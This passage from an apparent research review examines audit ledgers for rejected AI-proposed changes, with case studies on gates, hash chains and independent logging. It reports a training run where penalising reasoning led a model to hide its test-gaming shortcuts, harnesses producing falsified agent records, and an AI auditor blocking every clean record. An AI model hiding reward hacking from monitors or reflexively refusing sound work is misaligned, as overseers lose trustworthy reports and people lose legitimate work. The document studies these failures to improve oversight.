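A score of zero means the model repeats rejected edits as often as a random choice would, and a negative score means it repeats them less often. In the actual loops, Qwen scored −0.03 and Gemma +0.35, so neither did clearly better than a random choice despite reading the history. Mistral scored +3.11, so its odds of repeating a rejected edit were about 22 times those of a random choice.

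Compared with no history, the history lowered the repeat rate by 57 percentage points for Gemma and 36 for Qwen, but raised it by 31 for Mistral. The examples of failed tasks did not help the models avoid repeats, since deleting them and keeping the rest of the history lowered the rate by 17 points on average. Gemma's rate hardly changed. Mistral's fell by 31 points, but most of that drop disappeared when neutral text of about the same length replaced the examples, so the amount of text seems to have mattered more than its content. Qwen's rate fell by about as much when neutral text replaced the examples as when they were deleted without replacement, so for Qwen the content did matter.

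The most reliable way to reduce repeats was the status reminder described earlier, a sentence naming the edits that were already in use or had failed. Compared with a bare list of the same names, it lowered repeats by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding "Do not propose any of them" lowered the average repeat rate from 9% to 3%. Most of that further drop came from Mistral, and the drop narrowly missed the statistical threshold the researchers had set in advance.

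In these tests, the models made a single choice at points sampled from the loops. In an earlier experiment with complete loops, a one-sentence instruction not to repeat rejected edits lowered the repeat rate only from 33% to 29%. Naming the edits each time may explain the difference in results, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Models that reason at length before answering may need less help. In a comparison of two versions of another Qwen model, the version trained to reason before answering repeated rejected edits 6% of the time, compared with 38% for the other. All of these models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the rates may well be lower for a current proposer.

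The paper measures repeats, and fewer repeats need not produce a much better agent. Accuracy started at 0.75 in every loop and finished at an average of 0.83 for Gemma, 0.82 for Qwen and 0.81 for Mistral over each model's 12 loops, even though Mistral wasted about twice as many iterations as the others. The models had only 40 edits to choose from, and no run kept more than three, so there may have been few useful edits left to find with the extra iterations.

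### Blocking repeats with code

Code can prevent the repeats that a sentence in a prompt only makes less likely. If code removes the eight rejected edits from the list and accepts only edits still on it, the repeat rate is zero for every model. Search algorithms have done this since the 1980s with a "tabu list" of moves they may not make again. *Visible but Not Avoided* suggests such a filter for systems that must never repeat themselves, but does not test one. SkillOpt has a limited version. It stores each candidate's score under a hash of the whole file, and if the same file comes up again, it looks up the score instead of running the tests.

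Under audit-only retention, the strong guarantee depends on what the program does after it finds a duplicate. As explained earlier, the guarantee holds if the program only logs the duplicate and the test is repeatable. It fails if the program requests a replacement, even though the model has read none of the rejected proposals. Suppose the model proposes the March rule again in May, the program recognises it and requests another, and the second proposal passes. Had a different rule failed in March, the first May proposal would have gone to the gate as new and failed there, and the program would not have requested a second. The insurer can avoid this by requesting a fixed number of proposals each month and counting duplicates towards that number.

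Removing rejected options from a list the model sees also gives it feedback, even if no text mentions a rejection, because the model can infer what failed from what is missing.

The filter also has to recognise repeats. This is easy with 40 named edits, but the insurer's hashes match only exact copies. The insurer could instead compare how the rules route claims. If two candidates send each of the 1,000 holdout claims to the same destination, the gate must give them the same result, even if they are worded differently. The program has to run the new candidate to make this comparison, so it saves little computing time, but auditors could count distinct proposals more accurately.

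### Building on rejected candidates

Lineage reuse can keep a lower-scoring version as a step towards a better one. Suppose the insurer's rules route 900 of 1,000 claims correctly, and the model proposes paying all small water-damage claims quickly. This corrects 20 claims but misroutes 30 recurring leaks, so the score falls to 890. A second rule, which sends recurring leaks to a specialist before any other rule applies, changes nothing by itself because the present rules already send them there. With both rules the score would be 920, but the gate would reject the first for lowering the score and could reject the second for leaving it unchanged.

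Keeping the 890 version lets a system reach 920 by adding one rule at a time. If the system always started from the best version so far, the model would have to propose both rules at once.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for improving coding agents that works in this second way. The system starts with one agent, a program that lets a language model with frozen weights read and edit code. The agent modifies its own program, and a benchmark scores the new version. An archive keeps every version that still runs and can edit code, including those that score below their parents. At each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from the archive. It favours versions with high scores and few descendants, but every version has some chance of being picked. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes the code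 for it.

Over one such run, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Most agents attempted only 60 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of about six percentage points, so either drop could have been due to chance. A gate that accepted only improvements would still have rejected both agents.

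This is the strongest case against leaving rejected candidates unused, but it does not show how much an insurer would lose by doing so. The search might have found an equally good agent by another route. Measuring the loss would require comparing the archive with a system that keeps only the best version. The paper instead compares it with a system that always builds on the newest version that can still edit code, even if that version scored worse than the one before. In that system, a bad edit stays in place and makes later improvements harder. The full system did better on both benchmarks, though the main text shows the weaker system's results only as curves, without final scores.

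The insurer's gate does not have that weakness, because it returns to the last good version after every rejection. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a later archive system that can also rewrite its own procedure for making changes. The paper makes the same kind of comparison, using a version without an archive in which each new agent replaces its predecessor. A fairer test would add a system that keeps the best version and runs for the same number of iterations.

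Some of the benefit may be available without an archive. SkillOpt's candidates can combine up to four edits, so two changes that only work together can go through the gate as one proposal. The insurer could let the model submit a pair of linked rules in the same way. But larger proposals are harder to review, and when one fails, the ledger shows less about which part was at fault.

An insurer could also run an archive entirely outside the deployed system and send only its best descendant to the gate. That would keep the weak guarantee, and the archive would record the descendant's full ancestry for auditors. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive already supports both search and auditing. The gate would need a holdout not used to score the archive, because the best score among 80 versions on any set of cases is likely to be partly due to luck.

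### When feedback makes the record less informative

A record of rejected proposals is useful to auditors partly because it includes the model's own explanations. If a system rewards or penalises a model for what it writes, the model may learn to write differently while behaving the same way.

Google found an example in its own training, in a small run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut means getting a good score without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The run did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect, and Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

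By the end of training, the model used terms associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions had risen by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen an improvement while its behaviour got worse.

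In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the explanation that penalizing the reasoning text caused the change. It is also the closest thing to experimental support for keeping a record that nobody uses to train or select the model, although the record was written reasoning rather than rejected proposals, and each condition had only one run.

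How far the result applies to rejected proposals depends on what the insurer does with them. The closest case would be training the next proposer to avoid everything in the ledger, including the explanations. If the gate rejects a rule with the hypothesis "this avoids the slow fraud check", a model trained against that entry might stop proposing such rules. It might instead propose them with the hypothesis "this improves customer service", which would fill the ledger with harmless-looking reasons.

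Showing rejected entries to a model with frozen weights puts less pressure on its explanations, because nothing in the model changes permanently. Some pressure remains if the gate evaluates the hypothesis, since a proposer can then learn which explanations pass, as the optimiser in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* did. The insurer's gate tests only the rule, so a more appealing hypothesis does not help a proposal pass. Under audit-only retention, the rejected text affects neither the model's weights nor its prompt, so the ledger should not create this pressure.

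Explanations can be unreliable even without such pressure. In *Visible but Not Avoided*, two language models annotated 30 replies in which a proposer repeated a rejected edit. One found that 16 replies justified the choice by citing a task the agent had failed, and the other found 21. But when the researchers moved the failed tasks from one rejected edit to another, the proposers' choices did not shift with them. The hypothesis in a ledger entry is therefore good evidence of what the model wrote, but much weaker evidence of why it made the proposal.

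### Giving the proposer part of the record

An insurer could pass on only the verdict, a reason from a fixed list, or a summary, rather than hiding the whole ledger or showing all of it. Each of these options gives up the strong guarantee, but some reveal much more about the holdout than others.

Hamm and Zhang's limit on holdout error can roughly quantify this. The limit was 0.093 for the insurer's 24 proposals when the proposer learned only the verdicts. If every rejection comes with one of eight reasons, the number of possible histories grows by a factor of up to 8²⁴, and the limit rises to about 0.18. If the proposer also learns how many of the 1,000 claims each rejected rule got right, the limit rises to about 0.34. These are worst cases, and a real proposer would be unlikely to exploit the information so fully, but the protection weakens quickly as the proposer learns more about each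 rejection.

| What the proposer receives | Evidence that it helps | Limit on holdout error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, while code logs exact repeats | SkillOpt reuses stored scores, but the paper does not measure the saving | 0.093 |
| Its rejected proposals, marked "rejected" | A sentence stating their status cut repeats from 30% to 9% in *Visible but Not Avoided* | 0.093 |
| The proposals and one of eight reasons | None of these experiments tests this alone | 0.18 |
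| The proposals, reasons and exact scores | SkillOpt's buffer is similar, and removing it cost 1.6 to 4.6 points | 0.34 |
| A written summary | Removing SkillOpt's private notes cost 1.8 to 3.2 points | Depends on what the writer saw |

Marking proposals as rejected, without further detail, seems to offer the best tradeoff among these options. It had the clearest effect on repeats and gives the proposer no information about the holdout beyond the verdicts. Its effect on the quality of new proposals is unknown because the experiment measured only repeats. Giving a reason could help the model correct a specific fault that a rejection alone wouldn't identify, such as the harm to tenants in entry 47.

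Some reasons for rejection, such as bad formatting or an attempt to change the fraud checks, are safe to pass on because they reveal nothing about the 1,000 holdout claims. For other faults, the insurer could test the rejected rule on different data. The model that proposed entry 47 had read 400 claims from May. If adjusters have since settled the right destination for those claims, a program can run the rejected rule on them and show the model which ones it misrouted. The model would then get detailed examples but still learn only the verdict from the holdout. SkillOpt already does part of this, since its failure examples come from training tasks, but its buffer also includes the fall in score on the selection set.

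If the writer of a summary sees the full test results, the formula gives no useful limit, because free text has so many possible wordings. If the writer sees only the proposals and their verdicts, the limit stays at 0.093, because the summary cannot reveal more about the holdout than the verdicts do. In both cases, a summary makes it harder to trace a later proposal back to the rejection that inspired it, so the ledger should store each summary and list the entries that went into it.

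Whatever the proposer sees, the insurer should test the final version on cases that never influenced a proposal or a decision. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, the search scored agents on 50 tasks. The best agent solved 38.0% of those tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, which includes them. The agent had improved, but its score on the tasks that guided the search overstated the improvement. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9% without any feedback from Polyglot. The agent improved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

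SkillOpt keeps a separate test set for the same purpose, but test scores can still influence the researchers' choices. The paper's headline scores, 80.7 for spreadsheets and 66.9 for mathematics, match runs with non-default settings in its own comparisons. The paper doesn't explain how Yang and colleagues chose those settings. If they chose them after seeing the test scores, the headline scores will be somewhat too high.

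The insurer could set aside another 1,000 claims and use them once, at the end of the year. If the final rules scored 0.93 on the gate's holdout and 0.90 on these claims, the gap would be more than twice its standard error, and overfitting would be a likely explanation. New claims arrive every month, so the insurer can replace the set after each use.

The insurer could use the same fresh claims to measure how much performance it loses by keeping rejected proposals only for audit. It could run two copies of the proposer offline for a year, one that reads the ledger and one that does not, with the same gate and the same number of proposals. It could then test both final rule sets on claims that neither copy had seen. It would need several runs of each copy to separate the effect of the ledger from luck.

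## Reports from systems in use

A report from a working system can show that the design runs, what its gate rejects and which faults appear with real proposals, but it usually can't show that the gate helped. Suppose the insurer reports that its gate rejected 40 of 100 rules and that routing accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.92 over the year. Accuracy might have risen just as much with a looser gate, or with no new rules if customers filed simpler claims. To find out, the insurer would need a comparison group, such as the same claims routed by last January's rules.

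### Good records without better results

*Admitted Is Not Effective*, published in November 2026, made this comparison for a system that writes software. One agent plans a solution to each reported issue, another writes the code, a third reviews it, and a fourth responds to the review. All but the reviewer follow a set of written rules, which is the deployed artifact. After every ten pull requests (code changes submitted for merging), a fifth agent reads the review comments and proposes edits to the rules.

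The gate, called the Notary, combines code with a language model. The code checks that the review comments cited in a proposal exist. It also rejects any proposal that shares six consecutive words with the reviewer's hidden instructions, so that the rules can't simply copy the reviewer's criteria. The model then judges whether the cited comments show the same problem in two separate changes, whether the new rule is specific enough, and whether it contradicts an old one. An append-only ledger stores every decision with its evidence and reason.

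The researchers registered their plan in advance and used two open-source Python projects. They ran the loop four times, with 100 pull requests and ten rounds of proposals in each run. They then tried 120 new issues with both the original and the final rules, which took another 480 pull requests and brought the total to 880. The Notary decided on 89 proposals:

| Decision | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Accepted as a new rule | 46 |
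| Accepted as a merger of existing rules | 5 |
| Accepted as a replacement for an existing rule | 4 |
| Rejected for citing comments that did not exist | 8 |
| Rejected for unsupported evidence or a single instance | 25 |
| Rejected for a contradiction | 1 |

Detecting the eight invented citations is the clearest success, because code can do it without judging the rule. Most of the other rejections depended on the judgment of the same language model that had written the proposals. In a rehearsal, the model rejected a deliberately unsupported proposal all five times, but the researchers did not measure its error rate on real proposals.

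The accepted rules did not measurably improve the agents' results. The agents succeeded in 62 of 240 attempts at the new issues with the original rules and in 56 of 240 with the final ones. Eleven attempts succeeded only with the original rules and five only with the final rules. If the rules made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time. The test could easily have missed a small effect, since 103 of the 120 issues had the same result in all four attempts. Review comments fell from 114 to 100, but two sets of runs with identical rules had differed by 15 comments on one of the projects.

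The researchers think the loop had too little feedback to learn from. An earlier study had led them to expect about six review comments per pull request, but they got 0.45, so a typical round of proposals was based on four or five comments. The reviewer commented on only 42% of the changes that later failed the tests.

It is also unclear whether the agents followed the new rules. Of the 48 rules in the final sets, 31 require an agent to "verify" something, which leaves no trace in the code. The researchers therefore added two rules that were easy to check. Agents followed a rule to add one marked comment per changed file in 65% of files, but followed a similar rule for each changed function in only 16% of functions.

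The ledger recorded why the Notary accepted each rule, but not whether the problem it was meant to fix became less common. So neither the proposer nor the Notary had evidence for removing a rule, and the loop deleted none in 40 rounds. A size limit was supposed to force removals, but it allowed each agent 3,000 tokens of rules, and the longest set reached only 820.

A record like this can satisfy an auditor who asks whether the organisation followed its procedure, because each accepted rule has cited evidence and a recorded decision. Yet the rules as a whole had no detectable benefit. Good outcomes depend on whether the gate's criteria predict the result that people want. The insurer could connect the record to outcomes by adding a predicted effect to each accepted entry, such as "small leaks wait two days less for a decision", and entering the measured effect three months later.

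The paper estimates that testing each candidate set of rules before accepting it would take about 225 paired re-runs to detect a change of 0.2 comments per pull request, and each round contained only ten pull requests. The researchers also never ran the loop without the Notary, so the comparison applies only to the accepted rules and cannot show whether the 34 rejections prevented any harm.

### A trading rule that failed its last test

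The trading-research loop in *Hard to Fool* evaluates proposals by measured results, which avoids the Notary's main weakness but increases the risk from lucky results. Zhang reports about two dozen research campaigns, most of which found nothing that survived.

A proposal in the current version has two fields, a hypothesis and a rationale. The hypothesis must specify a time to trade, a condition built from approved market observations, and one of two approved types of options trade. In an earlier version, the model submitted Python code, which had to run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. The fixed format removes the need for a sandbox because there is no model-written code to run, but the model can't propose anything outside the approved vocabulary until a person extends it.

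The hash-chained ledger records refusals and crashes as well as results. An invalid proposal gets an entry but does not count towards the campaign's permitted trials. When a finding survives, the program exports it with its evidence, its limitations, the conditions that would invalidate it, and a stamp reading "execution_authorized: false". The stamp prevents a trade only if the trading software checks for it, so an organisation would still need permissions that keep research findings away from live accounts.

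The rule mentioned earlier, which failed on its holdout, was for trading options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 share index. The trade was to sell a combination of options that expired the same day. The seller receives a payment at the start and loses money, up to a fixed limit, if the fund falls far enough. The model proposed making this trade on Mondays and Tuesdays whenever the payment exceeded 10% of the options' "width", the most the seller could have to pay out.

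| Stage | Period | Trades | Average profit (% of width) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | January 2024 to August 2025 | 221 | 5.69 | 2.94 |
| Validation | August 2025 to February 2026 | 43 | 4.82 | 3.34 |
| Holdout | February to August 2026 | 72 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The program saves a permanent receipt before opening the holdout, and even a crash after that point uses up the single attempt. The rule passed eight of the nine holdout tests and remained profitable with trading costs doubled. But its average profit had fallen by about 90%, and it lost money in one half of the period, so the loop rejected it.

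This rule would have passed either a gate that required only a high Sharpe ratio in validation or one that required only a profit on the holdout. The case is therefore good evidence for testing a proposal in several ways, including on fresh data. The profit may have fallen because the early results were lucky or because the market changed, and one holdout period isn't enough to tell which.

### Faults that the tests missed

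Zhang also lists faults that the loop's tests did not catch at first. One proposed trade was a bet that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would rise overnight. It passed every validation test with a weekly Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56% of its profit came from the rise of the index. Once Zhang removed that part, the remaining profit was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The loop now makes this correction for trades of this type.

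In another campaign, four of 232 simple rules for buying funds passed the discovery stage. Some bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise. If a condition and its opposite both pass, the condition carries no useful information. These rules passed because owning the funds was profitable throughout the period, regardless of the signal. Validation rejected all three rules that reached it, and Zhang now reads each condition together with its opposite.

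A third campaign tested 138 hypotheses about a prediction market, where people trade on the outcomes of future events. The only one that passed used trading volume from the same period whose outcome it was predicting, which nobody could have known in time to act on. The loop now excludes such hypotheses as evidence.

Zhang's tests may also have rejected useful proposals. Two proposals failed a test that doubled the trading costs, although nobody had measured the original costs. A ledger entry that recorded only "failed at doubled cost" would make these rejections look better founded than they were. The entry should also state the cost assumed in the test and its source.

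Each correction changed the gate in response to earlier proposals. This is a sensible way to improve a test, but it means rejection rates from different campaigns are not directly comparable.

The evidence has other limits. Zhang built the system and wrote the report alone, and provides the full campaign records only on request. Outsiders can verify the hash chain of one published research plan, but not every result in the paper. Some campaigns used the earlier version that ran model-written code. Zhang also did not test the same proposals on a simpler gate, so the report gives examples of what this gate rejected but does not measure how much better it was than a simpler one.

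### Denied proposals that operators can delete

The ledgers in those two projects are append-only, but operational software often lets people tidy its records. One example is epicprod, which physicists in the ePIC collaboration use to manage large simulations. They are preparing an experiment at the Electron-Ion Collider (EIC), a future particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. EIC's *epicprod AI Proposals* describes how a language model or an ordinary program can propose changes to the catalogue of simulated datasets, such as putting some on hold because their input files have disappeared.

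Each proposal contains the exact operation and values that the software would use. A program checks that the operation is valid before anyone reviews it. When a person decides, the program checks that the dataset has not changed in the meantime. If the person approves, the program carries out the same operation that an operator could perform by hand. The AI components have permission to propose changes but not to make or approve them.

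The status of a proposal distinguishes several reasons why it might never take effect:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Proposed | Waiting for a person's decision |
| Executed | Approved and carried out |
| Denied | Turned down by a person |
| Withdrawn | Replaced by a newer proposal or cleared without a decision |
| Stale | The dataset changed before the decision |

An auditor who grouped the last three would overestimate how often people disagreed with the proposer. Reviewers can also rate a denial, which matters when an organisation uses denials to judge a model. A rating of "wrong" counts against the proposer's record, while a denial without a rating means that the proposal was sound but the reviewer decided against it. However, in EIC's code from July 2026, the entry for a denial has no field for a written explanation, so a later reader can learn who denied the proposal and when, but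 not necessarily why.

Denied proposals stay in the list, where people can read them, and they also affect later proposals. If a new proposal makes the same change to the same dataset with the same comment as a denied one, the software refuses to add it and returns the dataset's name to the program that proposed it. Because the check compares a hash of the change and the comment together, a model can send the same change back to the reviewers by rewording its comment.

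Operators can delete entries from the list to remove tests and clutter. The code includes a warning that this "removes decision history", but operators can still delete entries of any status, including denials. A separate event log records who deleted entries and how many, but not what the entries contained.

Suppose an operator denies a proposal to put a dataset on hold and later deletes its ledger entry. The event log still contains the model's comment from the original proposal and shows that somebody denied one proposal, but neither event identifies the dataset. The duplicate check also relies on the deleted entry, so the model can make the same proposal again. The insurer could avoid both problems by letting operators hide an entry from the usual view while keeping it in the ledger.

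The software also overwrites part of an entry when someone undoes an approved change. It returns the proposal to "proposed" and clears the approver's name and the date. The event log keeps the approval and the reversal as separate events, so an auditor would have to read both the log and the list to reconstruct what happened.

There is little evidence of how much people use these proposals. ePIC's *Production System* describes how epicprod manages real simulation campaigns and states that "canonical state changes by human hand", but does not mention the proposals list. In June 2026, ePIC announced a meeting about automating its monthly campaigns, a priority for 2026, and described the system as under development. The next month, ePIC (2026) called epicprod an operating production system.

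Neither the design document nor the description of the production system reports how many proposals were made, approved or denied. The list is meant to show each proposer's approval rate and the share of all changes that began with AI. Until ePIC publishes such figures, epicprod is more useful as an example of how to build a review system than as evidence of how well one works.

### What a refusal can prove

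*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a project at CLEARSY, a French company that works on safety-critical systems. The European Train Control System (ETCS) gives trains speed limits and permission to proceed. It relies on data about each line, such as the positions of transponders on the track, and errors in that data can affect how trains behave.

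Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted rules for checking this data and wrote scenarios for a train simulator. The paper documents one rejection, in which Claude produced a scenario file that had correct syntax and passed the project's parser, but the simulator would not load it. No invalid data entered the project.

The simulator rejected Claude's file because two checksums were missing. A separate program normally computes them from the contents of a scenario, but Claude's file had not been through that step. The simulator would also have rejected a file with perfect track data if it lacked the checksums. The rejection therefore shows that a plausible file could not bypass the loading check, but it does not show that the check could detect dangerous railway data.

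CLEARSY's other results provide better evidence about the content. Its engineers planted errors in a dataset and ran 42 of the rules on it. Seven rules reported violations, all of which matched planted errors, and 28 rules passed. The remaining seven had nothing to test, for example because the dataset contained no equipment of the relevant type. The software gives these a separate result, "NONE". If it had counted them as passes, an auditor would have believed that the gate had tested more than it had.

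These rules cover only a small part of the railway standards. Lecomte and Germain extracted 147 requirements, judged that 43 could be checked from the track data, and had rules for 22 of them. They also had 60 other rules for engineering practice and consistency. Claude drafted the rules, so it helped write the checks that would be applied to its own work. Human review is meant to restore the separation between proposing and checking. CLEARSY already required an engineer other than the author to review each rule, and it now requires the same for Claude's drafts.

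*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) gives a longer record of refusals. A research agent based on Claude runs chemistry calculations on additives for perovskites, materials used in solar cells. An auditing agent from OpenAI checks each new batch of files against written rules. If it blocks a batch, the research agent can't submit further production calculations or publish claims until it has fixed the problem, though calculations already under way continue.

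The first seven audits took place over two days. The auditor blocked the work five times, then passed it with reservations, and finally passed it outright. The number of findings fell from seven to zero, but the early audits covered a backlog of old work and the later ones covered only recent additions, so the drop does not by itself show rapid improvement. By 3 August there had been 21 audits, and a typical audit in the later period produced one to three findings.

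Across the 21 audits, the auditor raised 23 distinct findings, and 20 led to a fix that a later audit accepted. Dong and Chen count these 20 findings as closed, but acknowledge that closure does not independently prove the fault was real. The project ran no control condition, so nobody can establish which problems the research agent or its owner would have found without the audits. The auditing model also changed during the period, and the record doesn't include how much time people spent on the repairs.

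Dong and Chen's separate trial shows why a count of refusals needs a comparison. They created 30 artificial research records, 10 without defects and 20 with 43 planted defects in total. Two language models then audited the records under the same rules.

| Auditor | Planted defects found | Clean records blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 38 of 43 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 of 43 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.1 found slightly more defects, but it blocked all 30 records, so its verdicts were the same as those of a program that blocks everything without reading it. Many of its objections to clean records followed the literal wording of a rule that required a source for "each numeric entry", which included numbers the rule's author had not meant to cover. A ledger of these refusals would have looked thorough because each one cited a rule. The problem was visible because the 30 records included clean ones,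 which the live chemistry project did not have.

The trial can't rank the two models because they ran under different settings and the researchers had accidentally left the answer key in a public repository. Another agent found the mistake while auditing that repository, and Dong and Chen withdrew their description of the trial as sealed. The insurer could use the same idea more carefully by occasionally sending its gate a rule already known to be good or bad. It would have to label these rules as tests in the ledger so that they aren't counted as real proposals.

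### What exists and what is only planned

Several features that would make these records more useful do not exist yet, or depend on choices each user has to make.

| Source | Built | Planned, unfinished or optional |
|---|---|---|
| *Admitted Is Not Effective* | Evidence checks, a ledger and the 880-request test | Accepting a rule only after re-running affected cases, and removing it when its effect fades |
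| Zhang | Staged tests, a single-use holdout and a hash-chained ledger | A registered study of computer-chip rental prices that is waiting for data |
| EIC | Proposing, denying, undoing and deleting one type of catalogue change | Proposals that create records or act on the whole system |
| Lecomte and Germain | 82 data-checking rules, with tests of 42 on planted errors and three on a simulator database | A log of every proposal and verdict, counts from human review, and tests on all three simulator databases |
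| Dong and Chen | Live audits with stored reports and decisions | Storing the full exchanges with the models, and proof of which model gave each verdict |

The railway project's most important gap for audit evidence is the lack of a systematic log pairing each of Claude's proposals with its verdict. Engineers kept notes on problems they encountered, but the log is only planned for later use. The project can therefore describe one refusal in detail, but it has not published how many drafts its reviewers accepted, rejected or sent back.

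CrossAudit keeps the auditor's reports, but not the exact text the model received and returned. A later reader can inspect the reasons for a decision but cannot check whether the program left out part of the evidence or misread the model's reply. In the chemistry project, the controlling program detects changes to old reports but cannot prevent them. To prevent them, the owner has to turn on a repository setting.

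None of the five projects keeps rejected proposals solely for audit. The Notary's proposer reads the previous round's rejections and the reasons for them, and may cite a ledger entry as part of the evidence for a new rule. CrossAudit returns its findings to the research agent for repair. The railway project has no complete ledger to keep separate. The projects are useful for designing a gate and its records, but none directly measures what an organisation gains or loses by hiding rejected proposals from the proposer.

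## Tests of whether the record can serve as evidence

Suppose a tenants' association complains next year about how the insurer treats small claims, and an auditor turns to entry 47. Before relying on it, the auditor needs to know that:

- the ledger is complete, with an entry for every proposal the model made and every test the gate ran
- the entries are true to what happened and nobody has altered them since
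- it is possible to find the relevant entries and files
- the results still apply to the system in use.

A hash chain detects only changes made after the program has written an entry. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a program that lets a language model edit code, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified on all 28 records because nothing had changed since aider wrote them. The insurer's chain would also verify if the recording program had entered 0.87 for tenants instead of 0.80 on the day of the test.

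### Records with a single writer

The harness, the program that passes messages between an agent's model and its tools, usually also writes the agent's record. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only audit log, but only the harness wrote to it. The other 13 had nothing comparable. Language models from two companies read the source code and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, but no person checked this finding.

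Such records can lose material without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked calls that the model had made. A ledger with this fault would be missing some rejections, and the entries around the gap would look normal.

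To measure what readers can learn from these records, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks, twice each, and had three language models read the records. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the fault the agent had worked on in 91% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81%. Given only the final code, none exceeded 17%. The intermediate steps therefore contained most of what a reader needed to understand the run.

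The same readers were much worse at noticing that a record was false. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, altered or added one item in each copy. They used only changes subtle enough that a strong model, shown both versions, could not pick out the changed one more often than chance.

| Reader | Altered records identified as altered | Unaltered records wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
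| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five genuine records. Missing material was especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude answered no for 7 of the 14 records with an omitted reply and for 5 of the 13 genuine ones. DeepSeek answered no for 8 of the 14 with an omission and 11 of the 14 genuine ones, so neither model's answers helped identify the omissions.

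### What a second writer adds

Dai and colleagues then kept a separate log outside the harness. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program compared this log with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the outside log was an omission from the record, and anything found only in the record was an addition or an alteration.

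In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the records existed. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found that SWE-agent had dropped real calls in 15 of those 84. In an earlier test, with records from all five harnesses, it found 109 of 115 alterations. The false-alarm rate in that test is less certain. The program flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records with only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, and one after they added exceptions based on reading those records.

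They also gave a language model the comparison rules and asked it to write additions that would escape detection. The program missed 35 of 100. After a one-line fix, it caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also wrongly flagged two of 21 genuine records from one harness.

The outside log has to cover both the model and the tests. In one experiment, the harness recorded failed tests as passes and also reported them to the model as passes, so the message log contained the same false results. The process log still had the tests' real exit codes, and comparing these with the harness's record exposed all 11 false reports.

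For the insurer, a second writer could be a logging program that another department runs between the proposer and the rest of the system, with a separate count of how often the gate's test program runs. Suppose the ledger has 12 test results for the year but the test program ran 20 times. An auditor using the ledger would calculate a 46% chance that at least one worthless proposal passed a 5% test, when the actual chance was 64%. Comparing the two counts would reveal the eight missing tests without anyone having to read the proposals.

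This works only if all traffic goes through the logging program. Dai and colleagues enforced that by blocking every other network connection. An analyst who tests rules with a personal account on another computer would leave no trace in either record. The department that runs the logging program could also rewrite its log, but a model provider may keep its own copies. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside log exactly. Under audit-only retention, the second log needs the same access restrictions as the ledger, since it contains the same rejected proposals.

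### Finding the evidence

A complete and accurate ledger can still be hard to use. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much the arrangement of a record matters. Their system, QuantHarness, uses language models to turn a written request into a tested trading strategy. It stores the output of every stage, including those that later fail a check. Analyses after a run can read this store but cannot change it or send new measurements back into development.

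The test used 44 records from 30 tasks. In 16 records, the system approved a strategy and adopted it unchanged. In 14, the researchers altered the strategy after approval and the system refused to adopt it. In the other 14, the researchers made the same alterations but switched off the protective check, so the system adopted the altered strategy.

GPT-5.5 audited each record in three forms, for a total of 132 audits. The organised form had descriptive file names, links between related files and an index by type of evidence. The flat form contained the same files, but with numbers for names and no links or index. The third form contained only the final strategy and summary files. In each audit, the model had to find 12 or 13 items, such as the test reports, the reviewer's report and the approved code, and return the correct hash for each.

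| Form of the record | Required evidence recovered | Decisions reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Organised | 100.0% | 44 of 44 |
| Flat | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

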